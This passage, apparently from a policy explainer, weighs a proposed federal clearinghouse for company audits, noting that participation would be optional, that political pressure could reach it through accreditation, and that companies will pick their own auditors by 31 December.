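The clearinghouse would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but joining the fee scheme would be optional, so the companies with most to hide could stay out. It would also be a federal body, and the Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of such bodies. An administration that wanted friendlier audits could put pressure on the clearinghouse through its accreditation decisions. Spreading the audits among several firms and letting them publish their methods would make that pressure easier to notice. Congress would have to create the clearinghouse first, so companies will choose for themselves the auditors they hire by 31 December.
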